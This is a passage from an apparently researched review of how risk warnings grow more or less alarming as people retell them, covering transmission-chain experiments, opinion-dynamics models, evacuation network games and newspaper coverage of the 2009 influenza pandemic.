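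The University of Warwick also announced that stories about dreaded topics had become more negative "in every chain", but the paper's statistical tests concern averages, and only seven chains were on a dreaded topic. The press release names terrorism, disease outbreaks and natural disasters, among other hazards, but the experiment included none of these topics. The title refers to "hysteria", and the closest result to that was an average rise of 13 points on a slider.

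In the same press release, Hills says that the more people share information, the more resistant it becomes to correction. To test this, researchers would have to show the articles again at different points, for example to the second person in some chains and the sixth in others, and compare the effects. This experiment showed them again only to the sixth person.

The press release, itself a retelling, also made the message more alarming. It left out a reassuring result and added several frightening hazards that were not in the study.

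### Chains about diseases

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the fork experiment, but other researchers have run shorter chains about infectious diseases and vaccines. Their results give less reason to expect that alarm will always grow.

Acerbi (2022), in *From Storytelling to Facebook*, used chains of three people, who each rewrote a short story as if telling it to a friend. One story described an outbreak of 500 cases in a fictional American hospital. In 60 chains, the likely source was contact with contaminated faeces in the hospital's toilets, while in the other 60 the disease could spread by touch between people. The two versions survived about equally well, although earlier studies had found that disgusting details help a story survive.

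Acerbi suggests that both versions may have held people's attention because both involved a risk of infection. Two other stories in the same experiment did survive better when they contained a negative or threatening detail. He also asked a separate group of 1,200 people whether they would share the stories online. The negative detail made them more willing to share, but the threatening one made no significant difference. When sharing anonymously, people were less willing to pass on the disgusting version of the hospital story than the neutral one. So a detail that helps people remember a warning does not necessarily make them want to share it.

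Vaccines are a harder case, because a message about them can warn of either the vaccine or the disease. Jiménez, Stubbersfield and Tehrani (2018), in *An experimental investigation into the transmission of antivax attitudes*, invented both a disease, "dipherpox", and a vaccine against it. This avoids one weakness of the nuclear study, since nobody could have heard of dipherpox before. Their 64 participants, in 16 chains of four, read an article in which a doctor and a father disagreed about the vaccine. In half of the chains the doctor supported the vaccine and the father opposed it, and in the other half they swapped sides. The father always told an emotional story about his baby screaming and struggling to breathe, either after the injection or because of the disease.

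Jiménez and colleagues expected the case against the vaccine to survive better, and people's willingness to vaccinate to fall along the chain. Neither happened. Instead, the father's story survived better than the doctor's medical argument. About 39% of the participants said they would not vaccinate, even though the researchers had excluded anyone with a negative attitude to vaccines in general. But people at the end of the chain were no more likely to refuse than people at the start.

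Individual chains could still distort the article badly. According to the article, 95% of the population had received the vaccine. In one chain this became a "95% success rate", and later a claim that around 5% of babies had alarming side effects, including brain swelling. Anyone who read only that chain would have concluded that retelling makes vaccines sound more dangerous, but on average across the 16 chains it did not.

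These results do not directly contradict the nuclear study. Both sides of the dipherpox argument were about a danger, so the experiment could not show whether bad news outlasts good news. The chains were also short. In the study by Jagiello and Hills, the more negative messages came from position 5 onwards, and a chain of four people would have ended before that.

In a larger study about a real vaccine, *The echo in flu-vaccination echo chambers*, Giese, Neth and colleagues (2019) placed 208 people with negative attitudes to flu vaccination and 221 with positive ones in chains of three. Some chains contained only people who agreed with one another, and others were mixed. Participants passed on information that matched their own attitude and found such information more convincing when they received it. Because this happened on both sides, the messages did not shift against vaccination overall.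 Participants were also reluctant to change their minds in response to what they read.

The University of Konstanz's *Immune to influence* described existing beliefs about vaccination as resilient "even to the point of being immune to any influence at all". Giese and colleagues found only that people were reluctant to change their views. They had also selected participants who had a positive or negative attitude, and such people are probably harder to persuade than those who have never thought much about the subject.

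## A simple model of why concern grows or fades

Messages about nuclear power became more negative as people passed them on, while messages about the invented vaccine did not, on average, become negative about it. A simple arithmetic model can show how passing messages along repeatedly might raise alarm in one group and lower it in another. The model needs one rule for how a message changes the listener's concern and another for how the listener then changes the message.

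### How far a message moves the listener

Moussaïd and colleagues wrote the rule for the listener as an equation, with concern and the negativity share both measured from 0 to 1:

$$\text{concern after} = \text{concern before} + \alpha \times (\text{negativity share received} - \text{concern before})$$

The influence factor, α, is how far a listener moves from their own view toward the message, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A listener with an α of 0 ignores the message, and one with an α of 1 adopts its tone completely. Moussaïd and colleagues estimated α at 0.45, which is within the range of 0.3 to 0.5 found in earlier studies of social influence.

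Suppose someone with a concern of 0.30 receives a message with a negativity share of 0.81, the same share as in the triclosan articles. The gap is 0.51, and 45% of that is 0.23, so the person's concern rises to about 0.53. If someone started at 0.90, the same message would lower their concern to 0.86.

The unstressed group in the study by Popovic and colleagues began with an average concern of 0.26 and ended at 0.50, and the equation gives 0.51. The researchers used the averages to calculate an α of 0.43 for this group and only 0.23 for people who had just been through a stressful test of public speaking and mental arithmetic. These results are a weak test of the equation, because some α between 0 and 1 would fit any rise that stops short of the articles' share.

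The dread study provides a better test. Jagiello and Hills estimated separately how the change in concern depended on the message received, the person's initial concern and the person's knowledge. If the equation is right, the coefficient for the message should be α and the one for initial concern should be −α. The estimates were 0.450 and −0.505. The triclosan correlation was inflated because the researchers subtracted the same rating from both quantities, but the message coefficient does not have this problem. For a person with an initial concern of 0.30 and a knowledge rating of 0.3 who receives a share of 0.81, the dread study's fit gives a final concern of 0.56, close to the 0.53 above.

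Still, the equation compares the balance of a message with a rating of danger, and there is no obvious reason why a balanced message should pull everyone towards the middle of the danger scale. The equation also omits a constant of −0.14 from the line Moussaïd and colleagues fitted to their data. With it, the person in the example would end at 0.39 instead of 0.53. Omitting the constant is defensible if the drop it represents came from asking about chemicals first and triclosan afterwards, but the estimate of 0.45 does not by itself justify the simpler equation.

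### Why small biases grew in the simulations

A chain cannot become more alarming under this equation alone, because a listener always ends up somewhere between their own view and the message. The message becomes more negative only if people also change it.

In the 2015 simulations, each simulated person updates their concern with the equation and then makes small random changes to the message. Someone with a concern of 0.7 has a 70% chance of adding a negative statement and a 30% chance of dropping one. For positive statements, the chances are reversed. (The formulas printed in the paper have worried people adding reassurance, but this contradicts the rest of the paper and is presumably a misprint.)

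Under this rule, anyone whose concern is above 0.5 tends to make the message more negative, however negative it already is. Suppose a person with a concern of 0.6 hears a message that is 90% negative. Although the message is already more alarming than their own view, they become more worried and, on average, make it more negative. In a mildly worried group, the message therefore keeps getting more negative until it has almost no positive statements left. After 50 retellings, most of the simulated messages were either strongly negative or strongly positive.

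The same thing can happen when the original message contradicts what the group believes. Suppose everyone in a chain starts with a concern of 0.9, and the first person hears 6 negative statements and 14 positive ones. With an influence factor of 0.5, the value in the main simulations, that person's concern falls to 0.6. This is still above 0.5, so the retelling is likely to be slightly more negative than the original. The next person also started at 0.9 but hears a slightly less reassuring message, so they stay a little more worried and change the message a little more. On average, the message would become half negative after about 15 retellings and lose its last positive statement after about 31. The reassurance would therefore calm only the people near the start of the chain.

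With this influence factor, the message tends to become more negative if the group's initial concern and the message's negativity share add up to more than 1, and more positive if they add up to less. When the sum is close to 1, the outcome depends on chance. If a neutral message enters a neutral group and the first few people happen to drop reassuring statements, the next listeners become slightly more worried and tend to drop more of them. Across many such chains the average negativity share stays at 0.5, but in most individual chains it ends up far from 0.5.

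Moussaïd and colleagues also varied the influence factor. People kept their initial concern whatever they heard when it was 0, and adopted the tone of the message completely when it was 1. In the second case, a message with a share above 0.5 moved towards 1 and one below 0.5 moved towards 0, regardless of what the group had believed. Stronger influence therefore made the outcome depend more on the original message, but also made it less predictable when that message was close to balanced.

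In the most realistic simulations, people differed in their initial concern, which averaged 0.65 as in the experiment. The messages still became more negative, though less strongly than among like-minded people, and individuals' final levels of concern varied widely. At position 10, Moussaïd and colleagues found no significant difference between the simulated and human chains in either the messages (p = 0.57) or people's concern (p = 0.08). But only ten human chains reached that position, so the comparison could easily have missed a moderate difference.

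The simulated people add about as many statements as they drop, so their conversations stay about the same length, whereas the human conversations shrank to about a quarter of their original length by position 10.

### The resting point

Instead of assuming how people change a message, Jagiello and Hills estimated it from their data. They used a regression, a formula fitted to predict the negativity share of the message a person sent:

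$$\text{share sent} = 0.381 + 0.565 \times \text{share received} + 0.188 \times \text{initial concern} - 0.362 \times \text{knowledge}$$

Initial concern is the person's danger rating at the start, and knowledge is how familiar they said they were with the topic. Both run from 0 to 1. Judging by the number of observations, the fit leaves out the people at position 1, who received no message.

Feeding each result back into the formula simulates a chain. Jagiello and Hills did not do this, so the table only illustrates what their regression would imply if everyone in a chain had the same initial concern and knowledge. The less informed group has an initial concern of 0.4 and a knowledge rating of 0.3, while the better informed group has 0.2 and 0.7.

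| Group | Share at the start | After 1 retelling | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Resting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less informed | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Less informed | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Better informed | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| Better informed | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.38 |

The resting point is the share that the next person would, on average, pass on unchanged. Setting the share sent equal to the share received gives:

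$$\text{resting point} = \frac{0.381 + 0.188 \times \text{initial concern} - 0.362 \times \text{knowledge}}{1 - 0.565}$$

This formula does not include the starting message, which affects what the first few people hear. How alarming the message ends up depends on the people passing it on. The less informed group makes a balanced message more alarming and a wholly negative one less alarming. The better informed group makes an alarming message calmer until positive statements outnumber negative ones.

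Most of the difference between the two groups comes from knowledge. Reducing the less informed group's initial concern from 0.4 to 0.2 would lower its resting point only from 0.80 to 0.71. So this regression predicts that calm people who know little about a hazard still make a balanced message considerably more negative. For a group with an initial concern of 0.2, the resting point drops below 0.5 only if its members rate their knowledge above about 0.56. Few participants can have rated theirs that high, because the top third of ratings ranged from 0.39 to 0.71.

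The better informed group is therefore at the edge of the data, and its resting point is uncertain. The knowledge coefficient could plausibly be as weak as −0.18, which would put the resting point above 0.5. The resting point also depends on the topic. The separate regressions that Jagiello and Hills reported give the better informed group a resting point of 0.27 for food additives but 0.55 for nuclear power. A very alarming message about nuclear power would still become less alarming in such a group, but a balanced one would become slightly more alarming.

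These are also correlations. Participants were not assigned to be knowledgeable, and those who said they were may have differed from the others in ways that also affected what they wrote. The regression accounts for 46% of the variation in the messages, so an actual chain would vary much more from message to message than the rows of the table do.

The idea that repeated passing leads to a resting point is common in research on how culture and language spread. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes experiments in which chains of people learned a mathematical relationship from examples and passed it on. The chains moved towards relationships that people find natural, such as an upward-sloping straight line, whatever relationship the first person received. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* cites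 a mathematical proof that, under certain conditions, such chains converge to what the learners expected before they saw any examples.

Even weak expectations can change a message as it is passed along. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which adults learned an artificial language from the previous person's output. Each learner had only a weak bias against unpredictable variation, but the variation gradually disappeared as the language passed from person to person. Language models may also have resting points, which *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) calls "attractors".

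### Extremes or a resting point?

For long chains, the simulations predict that messages move away from the middle, and that a small difference at the start can decide which extreme they reach. The regression instead predicts that all messages in the same group move towards a single resting point, which can be well short of either extreme.

This depends on whether differences between messages grow or shrink when people retell them. Suppose two people with the same initial concern and knowledge receive messages whose negativity shares differ by 0.10. According to the regression, the shares in the messages they send will differ by about 0.06 on average. In the simulations, with 20-statement messages and an influence factor of 0.5, the difference would grow to about 0.105.

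The written messages in the dread study therefore did not behave like the simulated ones. The regression gave a figure of 0.565 with a standard error of 0.065, which is clearly below 1, the value at which differences would neither grow nor shrink. Spoken conversations might behave differently, but Moussaïd and colleagues did not report the equivalent figure for their chains. So far, the evidence that messages settle at a level that depends on the people in the chain is stronger than the evidence that small biases keep growing until nothing positive is left.

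### Why a single correction wears off

In the regression, each retelling shrinks the gap between a message and the resting point to 56.5% of its previous size. After two retellings, 32% of the gap is left, and after five, 6%. The gap shrinks at the same rate for a correction as for the original message.

Suppose a message in the less informed group has settled at 0.80, and someone corrects it back to 0.50. The next three people will pass on 0.63, 0.70 and 0.75, just as they would if the chain had started with a balanced message. About two thirds of the correction is gone after two retellings, even though nobody has disputed it or tried to mislead anyone.

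The same arithmetic suggests that the dread study had little chance of detecting a lasting benefit from rereading the articles. Rereading may have reduced the rise in negativity by about 30% at position 6. Two retellings later, at position 8, the reduction would be only about 10%, far too small to detect in seven chains.

A correction lasts longer if it informs the people who will pass the message on. If everyone in the less informed group had a knowledge rating of 0.5 instead of 0.3, the resting point would fall from 0.80 to 0.63 and stay there. Informing only one person in the middle of the chain isn't enough, because the uninformed people further along would gradually make that person's calmer message more alarming again. The information has to reach the later participants as well, for example through a public campaign before the warning arrives. It also has to affect what people write.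 Making people more confident that they understand nuclear power would raise their knowledge rating but might not change their messages.

Another option is to attach the source to every message. If each person in the less informed group gave equal weight to a balanced article and the message they received, the resting point would be about 0.68. Nobody has measured how much weight people would give an article they saw every time, so this figure shows only that repeated correction can have a lasting effect where a single correction does not.

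### What the straight line leaves out

The regression can give impossible results. For a group with an initial concern of 0.4 and no knowledge, the resting point would be 1.05, but a message can't be more than 100% negative. The formula also ignores changes in the message's length and people who decide not to pass it on.

An earlier simulation includes some of the behaviour that the formula omits. Moussaïd (2013), in *Opinion Formation and the Collective Dynamics of Risk Perception*, placed 2,500 simulated people on a grid. They could search the media and exchange items of information with their eight neighbours. The media contained 101 items, spread evenly from completely reassuring to completely alarming. People gave full weight to items close to their own view, gave less weight to items further away and ignored those that strongly contradicted it. They became more active when they learned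 something new, and otherwise gradually lost interest.

When people in the simulation talked a lot but rarely searched for themselves, they formed clusters of worried neighbours next to clusters of unworried ones, although everyone had access to the same media. They also knew less of the available information. When people both talked and searched a lot, they converged on a risk perception of about 0.5. This result depended on Moussaïd's choice to make the media perfectly balanced. If most of the items had been alarming, people who searched thoroughly would presumably have ended up alarmed.

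In the 2013 simulation, a worried person might ignore a very reassuring message but pay some attention to a milder one, so a correction may fail because it is too reassuring. The regression does not include this effect, because in it a very reassuring message always has more effect on the next person than a mildly reassuring one.

### When fear spreads through a group

Outside a chain, people can compare their concern with that of everyone around them. *Adaptive behaviour during epidemics* (O'Gara, Kasman and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated epidemic among 1,000 people with about six contacts each. Each person has a level of fear, which is the probability that they will isolate themselves when exposed to a frightened contact. After each round, everyone's fear moves a small step towards the average fear of their contacts, a mechanism the researchers call social risk appraisal.

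People who move towards an average can become more afraid on average if everyone's steps are the same size. For example, six people all know one another, and five have a fear of 0 while one has a fear of 0.6, so the average is 0.1. Each of the five calm people has a frightened contact, so all five move up by 0.01, while the frightened person moves down by 0.01. The total rises by 0.04. If this continues, they all meet just below 0.3, almost triple the original average. If they had instead moved by a fixed percentage of the gap, the frightened person's larger drop would have exactly cancelled the five small rises, and the average would have stayed at 0.1.

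Fear therefore grows in this model when most people have almost none and a few have a lot. In one set of simulations with this pattern, average fear rose from about 0.05 to 0.1 over 150 rounds. In another set, the average also started at about 0.05, but fear was spread more evenly, and about 50 people with very little fear hardly changed their minds. These people lowered their contacts' fear, and the average fell to about 0.01.

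Frightened people caught the disease less often in these simulations because they isolated themselves. When fear grew, fewer people became infected than in a version where each person's level of fear stayed fixed. When fear faded, more people became infected, and the epidemic peaked later and more sharply. In one small example, some people caught the disease only when people could influence one another. They had started out more afraid than those who caught it only without that influence, but their calmer contacts made them less afraid, so they isolated themselves less.

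O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured very well the conditions that decide between these outcomes, including how fear is distributed and how quickly people conform. Other epidemic models, including those in *Impact of opinion dynamics on recurrent pandemic waves* and *Modelling opinion dynamics during crises as complex contagion with feedback* (2026), assume that people combine their own assessment of the risk with the average assessment of their contacts. The 2026 paper gives a person's own assessment a weight of 0.6 and their contacts' average a weight of 0.4. Under this rule, people keep responding to the risk as they see it, so their contacts cannot pull them away from their own judgement indefinitely.

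*Networked risk perception and behavioral bubbles* (2026) offers some evidence that communities influence one another's sense of risk. It examined how much people in different towns moved around during a pandemic. Towns with similar populations and conditions but no social connections between them did not change their behaviour together, as they should have if people were responding only to their own circumstances. However, movement data cannot show whether people were following their contacts' average fear, copying their behaviour or hearing more alarming messages from them.

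## Human experiments in which alarm spreads less

People do not always make a warning more alarming when they pass it on. Reassurance spread faster than warnings in a series of online games about a possible disaster, where a false alarm cost money and players could hear from several others at once. Most experiments with stories and product descriptions found that people were more likely to pass on bad news than good news, though this depended on the kind of bad news and on whether people were retelling it or deciding what to share.

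### Stories that grew darker

In *The sky is falling*, Bebbington, MacLeod and colleagues had 92 chains of four people retell a story that mixed good, bad and ambiguous events. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), who later gave the same text to a language model in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, say it is about a girl flying to Australia. She gets a free upgrade to business class, sits near a man with a nasty cold, and sees a man take an old woman's bag, either to help her or to rob her.

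As people passed the story along, they kept the bad events more often than the good ones and increasingly gave the ambiguous events a bad meaning. When more of the bad events survived, people also interpreted the ambiguous ones as bad more often.

A message can also become more negative when people read its ambiguous statements as signs of danger. Suppose a message has two negative statements, two positive ones and two ambiguous ones, such as "Regulators are reviewing this ingredient". Its negativity share is 0.50. If the next person takes both ambiguous statements as negative, the share rises to 4/6, or 0.67, even though both positive statements are still there.

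Participants may have kept the man with the cold because a story about an uneventful flight would be dull, a reason that may not apply to a risk briefing. In Cognition and Culture's *The sky is falling* (2017), an online discussion of the experiment, Piers Kelly asked what would have happened if participants had been told that the story was true.

Bad news does not always survive retelling better than good news, either. In *Social transmission favours the 'morally good' over the 'merely arousing'*, Stubbersfield, Dean and colleagues (2021) used transmission chains to test whether morally bad content survives better because it is negative, or morally good content does because people value helpfulness. As the title indicates, the morally good content survived better.

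### What a threat adds to bad news

In *Origins of sinister rumors*, Blaine and Boyer (2018) tested whether people prefer to pass on threats in particular, such as a running shoe that can sprain your ankle, or negative information of any kind, such as a shoe that smells. They ran three chain studies and a fourth study of what people wanted to hear more about.

ACSH, an American advocacy group that writes about science and health, describes the design. The products were a hair dye, a running shoe and an acne medication. Each product description had eight sentences: two mentioned a threat, two mentioned some other drawback and four were neutral. Twenty-five people chose seven sentences to pass on, the next 25 chose six of those, and so on for five steps. That would leave three sentences, so each of the original eight would have a 3 in 8 chance of surviving if people chose at random.

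Because people selected sentences and did not rewrite them, they could not distort or add anything. They also had little need to remember the text. The experiment therefore isolates what people choose to pass on, whereas the results of an ordinary chain also depend on what they remember.

Threats survived better than the other drawbacks and much better than the neutral sentences. They still lasted longest when Blaine and Boyer described the harm as rare or gave it a probability of 2%. When the descriptions also included benefits that almost everyone would get, the benefits lasted almost as long as the threats. In the fourth study, people asked for more detail about the unlikely threats 63% of the time, compared with 38% for other drawbacks and 34% for benefits.

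The negativity share would not reflect this preference for threats. If a message starts with two threats and two complaints about smell, and people drop the complaints, the share is 1 before and after, even though the message is now entirely about danger.

Washington University in St. Louis' *New research by Blaine and Boyer in Evolution and Human Behavior* says the preference for threats holds even when the dangers are "extremely unlikely". But a 2% chance of injury from a shoe is not extremely unlikely, and most buyers would want to know about it. In the version of the task that Acerbi and Stubbersfield reproduce, the message was for a friend who was thinking of buying the product, so people may have mentioned the danger simply to be helpful.

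Speakers may also benefit from mentioning threats. *Threat-Related Information Suggests Competence* compared texts that mentioned a threat with texts that mentioned something merely negative. In one pair about trekking in the Amazon, one text mentioned leeches that cause deep burns and the other mentioned the region's poverty. Blaine and Boyer cite earlier findings that people judge a source who mentions a threat to be more competent. They suggest that some people may share threats to look well informed, but doubt that this is the only motive.

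### Retelling is not the same as sharing

Acerbi found that the preference for threats weakens when people decide whether to share a whole text. People in his experiments said they would share the stories 27% of the time on an anonymous site and 18% of the time with friends.

*Individual choose-to-transmit decisions reveal little preference for transmitting negative or high-arousal content* reports six online studies with people in the United States. In the first two, participants more often chose to pass on short texts that were positive and calm. This is compatible with Blaine and Boyer's findings, because their participants were choosing facts about one product, and someone can prefer pleasant stories in general and still tell a friend that a hair dye causes burns.

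Attenuation can therefore happen before anyone retells a warning, because most people who read it say nothing. A chain experiment cannot detect this, because everyone in it has to pass the message on.

### People who had just been under stress

In the single-step triclosan study by Popovic and colleagues, half of the participants first had to give a speech to two expressionless interviewers in white coats and then count down from a four-digit number in steps of 17. The others made notes without an audience and counted down silently in ones. The researchers recruited 146 people and analysed results from 141 of them.

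After people read the articles, concern about triclosan rose by 11 points out of 100 in the stressed group and by 23 in the unstressed group. This is why the stressed group had a lower influence factor (0.23 against 0.43).

The stressed readers also started out slightly more concerned, at 33 against 26, so the articles had less room to raise their concern. This higher start explains only about 3 of the 12 points by which the groups' rises differed, since a person starting at 33 would have risen by about 21 points with the unstressed group's influence factor. After the reading, the stressed group averaged 44 and the unstressed group 50, a less striking difference than the halving of the rise.

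The results for the messages that people wrote depend a lot on the measure. The last row of the table is calculated from the rounded percentages above it, so its figure for the articles differs slightly from the 0.81 that Popovic and colleagues report.

| Sentences | Articles | Messages, unstressed group | Messages, stressed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 36% | 43% | 37% |
| Positive | 9% | 13% | 14% |
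| Neutral | 55% | 44% | 49% |
| Negativity share | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The unstressed group mostly left out neutral material, so negative sentences rose from 36% to 43% of all sentences. By that measure, the group seems to have amplified the warning. However, positive sentences also rose by 4 percentage points, which was a larger relative increase because they started from such a low level. The negativity share therefore fell slightly.

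The stressed group wrote less alarming messages than the unstressed group on both measures. Popovic and colleagues estimated that the stressed group's negativity share was 0.075 lower among people of the same gender and with the same initial concern (p = 0.012).

People who felt more stressed when they rated triclosan were also more concerned about it, and those who felt more stressed at the start of the session later wrote more negative messages. These correlations were weak, between 0.19 and 0.28. But the more a person's level of the stress hormone cortisol rose, the less their concern increased after they read the articles. Popovic and colleagues point out that the feeling of stress faded soon after the test, while cortisol stayed high for the rest of the session. They suggest that the hormone turns attention away from bad news as the body calms down.

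The evidence on the effect of taking the stress test is stronger than the evidence on the effect of feeling stressed, because Popovic and colleagues randomly assigned who took the test but not who felt stressed. An anxious person may well both feel stressed in a laboratory and worry about chemicals. When Bebbington and colleagues tried to change people's anxiety directly by showing them videos, the more anxious people did not pass on more bad news.

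Neither experiment used fear of the hazard itself. Popovic and colleagues expect that when the hazard causes the stress, as news of an epidemic might, people will pay more attention to the bad news.

### An evacuation game with money at stake

In the experiments described so far, nobody lost anything by believing a false warning. In *Collective communication and behaviour in response to uncertain 'Danger' in network experiments* (2020), Shirado, Crawford and Christakis had players lose money for believing a false warning as well as for ignoring a true one. They recruited 2,480 people online and put them in 108 groups of 10, 20, 40 or 60. Each player started with $2 and could pay $1 at any moment to "evacuate". In half of the groups, a disaster struck after 75 seconds and wiped out the money of everyone who had stayed. Players who avoided the disaster, or were in a group without one, also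 earned 10 cents for every other player who had made the right choice.

At the start, the researchers told one player in each group, the informant, whether the disaster would come. The others knew only that it might. Each player was connected to four others and could press a button that turned their marker blue for "safe" or red for "danger", which those four could see for five seconds. The informant's four contacts knew who the informant was. Players who evacuated could send no more signals.

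The bonus gives people a reason to warn others truthfully. It also slightly favours leaving. Write p for the chance of a disaster and E for the number of other players who would leave if one were coming. By the payoffs, a player does better on average by leaving when

$$p > \frac{1}{2 + 0.1E}$$

The threshold is 0.50 if nobody else would leave and 0.33 if ten others would. Shirado and colleagues are right that staying is irrational at even odds, but they had not told players the odds, so someone who thought disasters were rare could sensibly stay.

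Safe signals spread faster than danger signals whether or not a disaster was coming, so when one was coming, false reassurance spread faster than true warnings. In groups of 20 facing a disaster, about 40% of the players were showing a safe signal within ten seconds, although almost none of them knew whether it was true. A signal's accuracy made no detectable difference to how fast it spread.

Of the 152 uninformed people who played alone, 43% evacuated. Connected players made fewer needless evacuations than people who played alone, but when a disaster was coming, they also made fewer necessary ones, except in some small groups where players' contacts tended to know one another. In the groups of 20 that faced a disaster, players earned an average of 47 cents, instead of the $2.90 each would have had if everyone had heeded the informant.

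A danger signal from a contact affected players more than a safe signal did, which fits the findings that people are drawn to threats. But safe signals had more effect overall because many more people sent them. Players who had received no signals were more likely to announce safety than danger. Each safe signal multiplied its recipients' evacuation rate by about 0.6, so two would cut it to roughly a third (0.6² = 0.36).

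About 160 people who played the game in classrooms explained what they had been thinking. Some took the absence of news as good news and told their contacts that all was well. Others panicked and sent a danger signal without having heard anything. Many repeated a signal to make sure people were paying attention, but when informants did this, their contacts often thought the informants were having doubts, and sometimes did not pass on a true warning.

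One possible explanation is that the frightened players left and the calm ones kept signalling. Shirado and colleagues tested this with another 1,280 people. In some groups, players could keep signalling after they evacuated, and in others they could see which of their contacts had left. Both changes increased necessary evacuations in some networks, but connected players were still less likely overall to evacuate than people playing alone. The departure of frightened players therefore explains at most part of the result.

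### What changed after several disasters

People learn something from a disaster they failed to escape. *Individual and collective learning in groups facing danger* (Shirado, 2022) repeated the game for four rounds with half the stakes, in groups of about 15. In total, 2,786 people took part in 180 sessions, including some supplementary tests. After every round, players found out whether the disaster had struck and whether they had chosen correctly. Some played alone, some kept the same contacts throughout, and some could drop contacts or choose new ones between rounds, after seeing how those people had done. The informant stayed the same in the main sessions, but the other players did not know who it was.

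The table shows how many players evacuated when a disaster was coming.

| Condition | Evacuated in round 1 | Increase by round 4 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 23% | 22 |
| Same contacts throughout | 21% | 33 |
| Could change contacts | 19% | 47 |

The first round only partly repeats the 2020 result. Safe signals again outnumbered warnings, and connected players again made fewer needless evacuations, but they were not significantly less likely than isolated players to make a necessary one. Shirado nevertheless writes that communication reduced necessary evacuations. In the 2022 data, people playing alone were already so reluctant to leave that communication had little room to reduce evacuations further. The evidence that groups favour reassurance is therefore stronger than the evidence that people are less safe in a group than alone.

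By the fourth round, false safe signals still came first, but true warnings followed immediately and many people left. Accurate signals spread further than inaccurate ones, unlike in round 1. The improvement was significantly larger for people who could change their contacts than for people playing alone. For those who kept the same contacts, the difference from playing alone could have been chance (p = 0.146).

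Players seem to have needed both to become more responsive to warnings and to find someone worth listening to. Connected players who had been through a disaster in round 1 were more likely to evacuate in round 2, even when no disaster was coming, so experience at first made them more cautious but not more discerning. Players also tended to connect to people who had chosen correctly, accepting 78% of links to them but only 51% of links to people who had chosen wrongly. As a result, informants gradually gained followers.

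Shirado then made a different player the informant in each round, so a good record no longer identified a good source, and groups improved less. Shirado also had 567 new people play in copies of the networks that experienced players had built, with informants in the same well-connected positions. In a disaster, these new players did no better than other beginners.

### Which differences could reverse the direction

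The evacuation game differs from the hazard chains in almost every respect, so the contrast between their results has several possible causes.

| Feature | Chains about triclosan or nuclear power | Evacuation game |
|---|---|---|
| What people send | A message in their own words | A blue or red signal |
| People each player can hear from | One | Four in 2020, about four on average at the start in 2022 |
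| Sending something without having received anything | Impossible | Allowed |
| Saying nothing | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Cost of acting on a false alarm | None | Half of the starting money |
| Finding out who was right | Never | After the game in 2020, after each round in 2022 |
| Result measured | Tone of the message, concern | Signals sent, evacuation |

Alarm may have spread less in the game mainly because players could signal without having any information. In a chain, the first person has just read about harms, and everyone else receives a message that mentions some. In the game, most players had nothing to report, and their guesses were mostly reassuring. These signals, which are births in the terms used for the chains, crowded out the one message from a reliable source. Warnings would presumably do much better if uninformed players could signal only after receiving a signal.

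Having several contacts probably matters as well. In a chain, each person hears from only one other, so nothing contradicts a frightening message. In the game, someone who received an informant's warning could also receive signals from up to three other people. This explains how reassurance could cancel a warning, but not why there was more reassurance to begin with. In a group that starts out nervous, signals from several contacts could just as easily outweigh an accurate all-clear.

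Of the possible explanations, the loss from acting on a false alarm has the best theoretical argument behind it. In *The Effect of Induced Fear on Culturally Transmitted Credulity Assessments*, Samore argues that people readily believe rumours of danger because staying alert for nothing usually does less harm than ignoring a real threat. *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* reports that people find statements about hazards more believable than statements about benefits. The evacuation fee means that players lose money if they act on a false alarm, which should weaken this tendency. However, when Shirado and colleagues lowered the fee, connected players still mostly stayed. The size of the loss may matter less than whether heeding a warning requires people to do anything at all, which it doesn't when someone just tells a friend that nuclear power is dangerous.

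This also makes the two sets of results easier to reconcile. Many players said they needed more persuasion to evacuate than to send a danger signal. A message can therefore become more alarming as it spreads even if few people act on it. In that case, researchers who measured only tone would find amplification, while those who measured only evacuation would find the opposite.

Feedback, by contrast, does not consistently push people towards alarm or calm. It led people to heed warnings in the groups that faced disasters, and made no clear difference to how many left in rounds without a disaster. It also requires a hazard where people quickly find out who was right. If someone warns a friend about triclosan, the friend will probably never find out whether the warning was justified, and so has no record to use in choosing a better source next time.

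## Risk messages in the press and in organisations

Newspapers and large organisations leave written records, so researchers can sometimes compare an original warning with the version that was passed on. In ten European countries, newspapers made the 2009 influenza pandemic sound more alarming than health authorities did. At NASA, by contrast, managers put the risk of losing a space shuttle about a thousand times lower than working engineers did.

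### H1N1 influenza in the newspapers

After the H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009, critics accused the media of exaggerating the danger. Rossmann, Meyer and Schulz (2018), in *The Mediated Amplification of a Crisis*, compared 243 press releases with 2,077 newspaper articles published between March 2009 and March 2011. The releases came from health ministries and international bodies such as the World Health Organization. The articles came from one quality newspaper and one widely read tabloid in most countries, and from two quality papers in Italy and Spain, which had no comparable tabloids.

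The researchers coded each text for conflict and dramatic content rather than calculating a negativity share. Conflict included experts disagreeing about the vaccine, and dramatic content included deaths, emotional language and stories about individuals. They also coded how the text presented the pandemic, counting an emphasis on consequences, uncertainty or conflict as amplifying the risk, and an emphasis on reassurance, new evidence or action as reducing it.

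The newspapers contained more conflict and drama than the releases, and they emphasised the risk more and the reassurance less. Tabloids covered much the same content as the quality papers, but more emotionally. Some of the alarm was already in the releases, because an authority can hardly warn people about a pandemic without mentioning the damage it may do. Journalists then emphasised that damage more. Rossmann and colleagues advise authorities to put less conflict, emotion and personal drama in their releases, since these are easier to avoid than mentions of damage.

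Newspapers added a lot of alarm once vaccination began in autumn 2009. Authorities recommended the vaccine but probably issued few press releases after that, while journalists questioned its quality and effectiveness. Public worry seemed to shift from the virus to the vaccine's side effects. As in the dipherpox experiment, a message can become more alarming about a vaccine without increasing fear of the disease.

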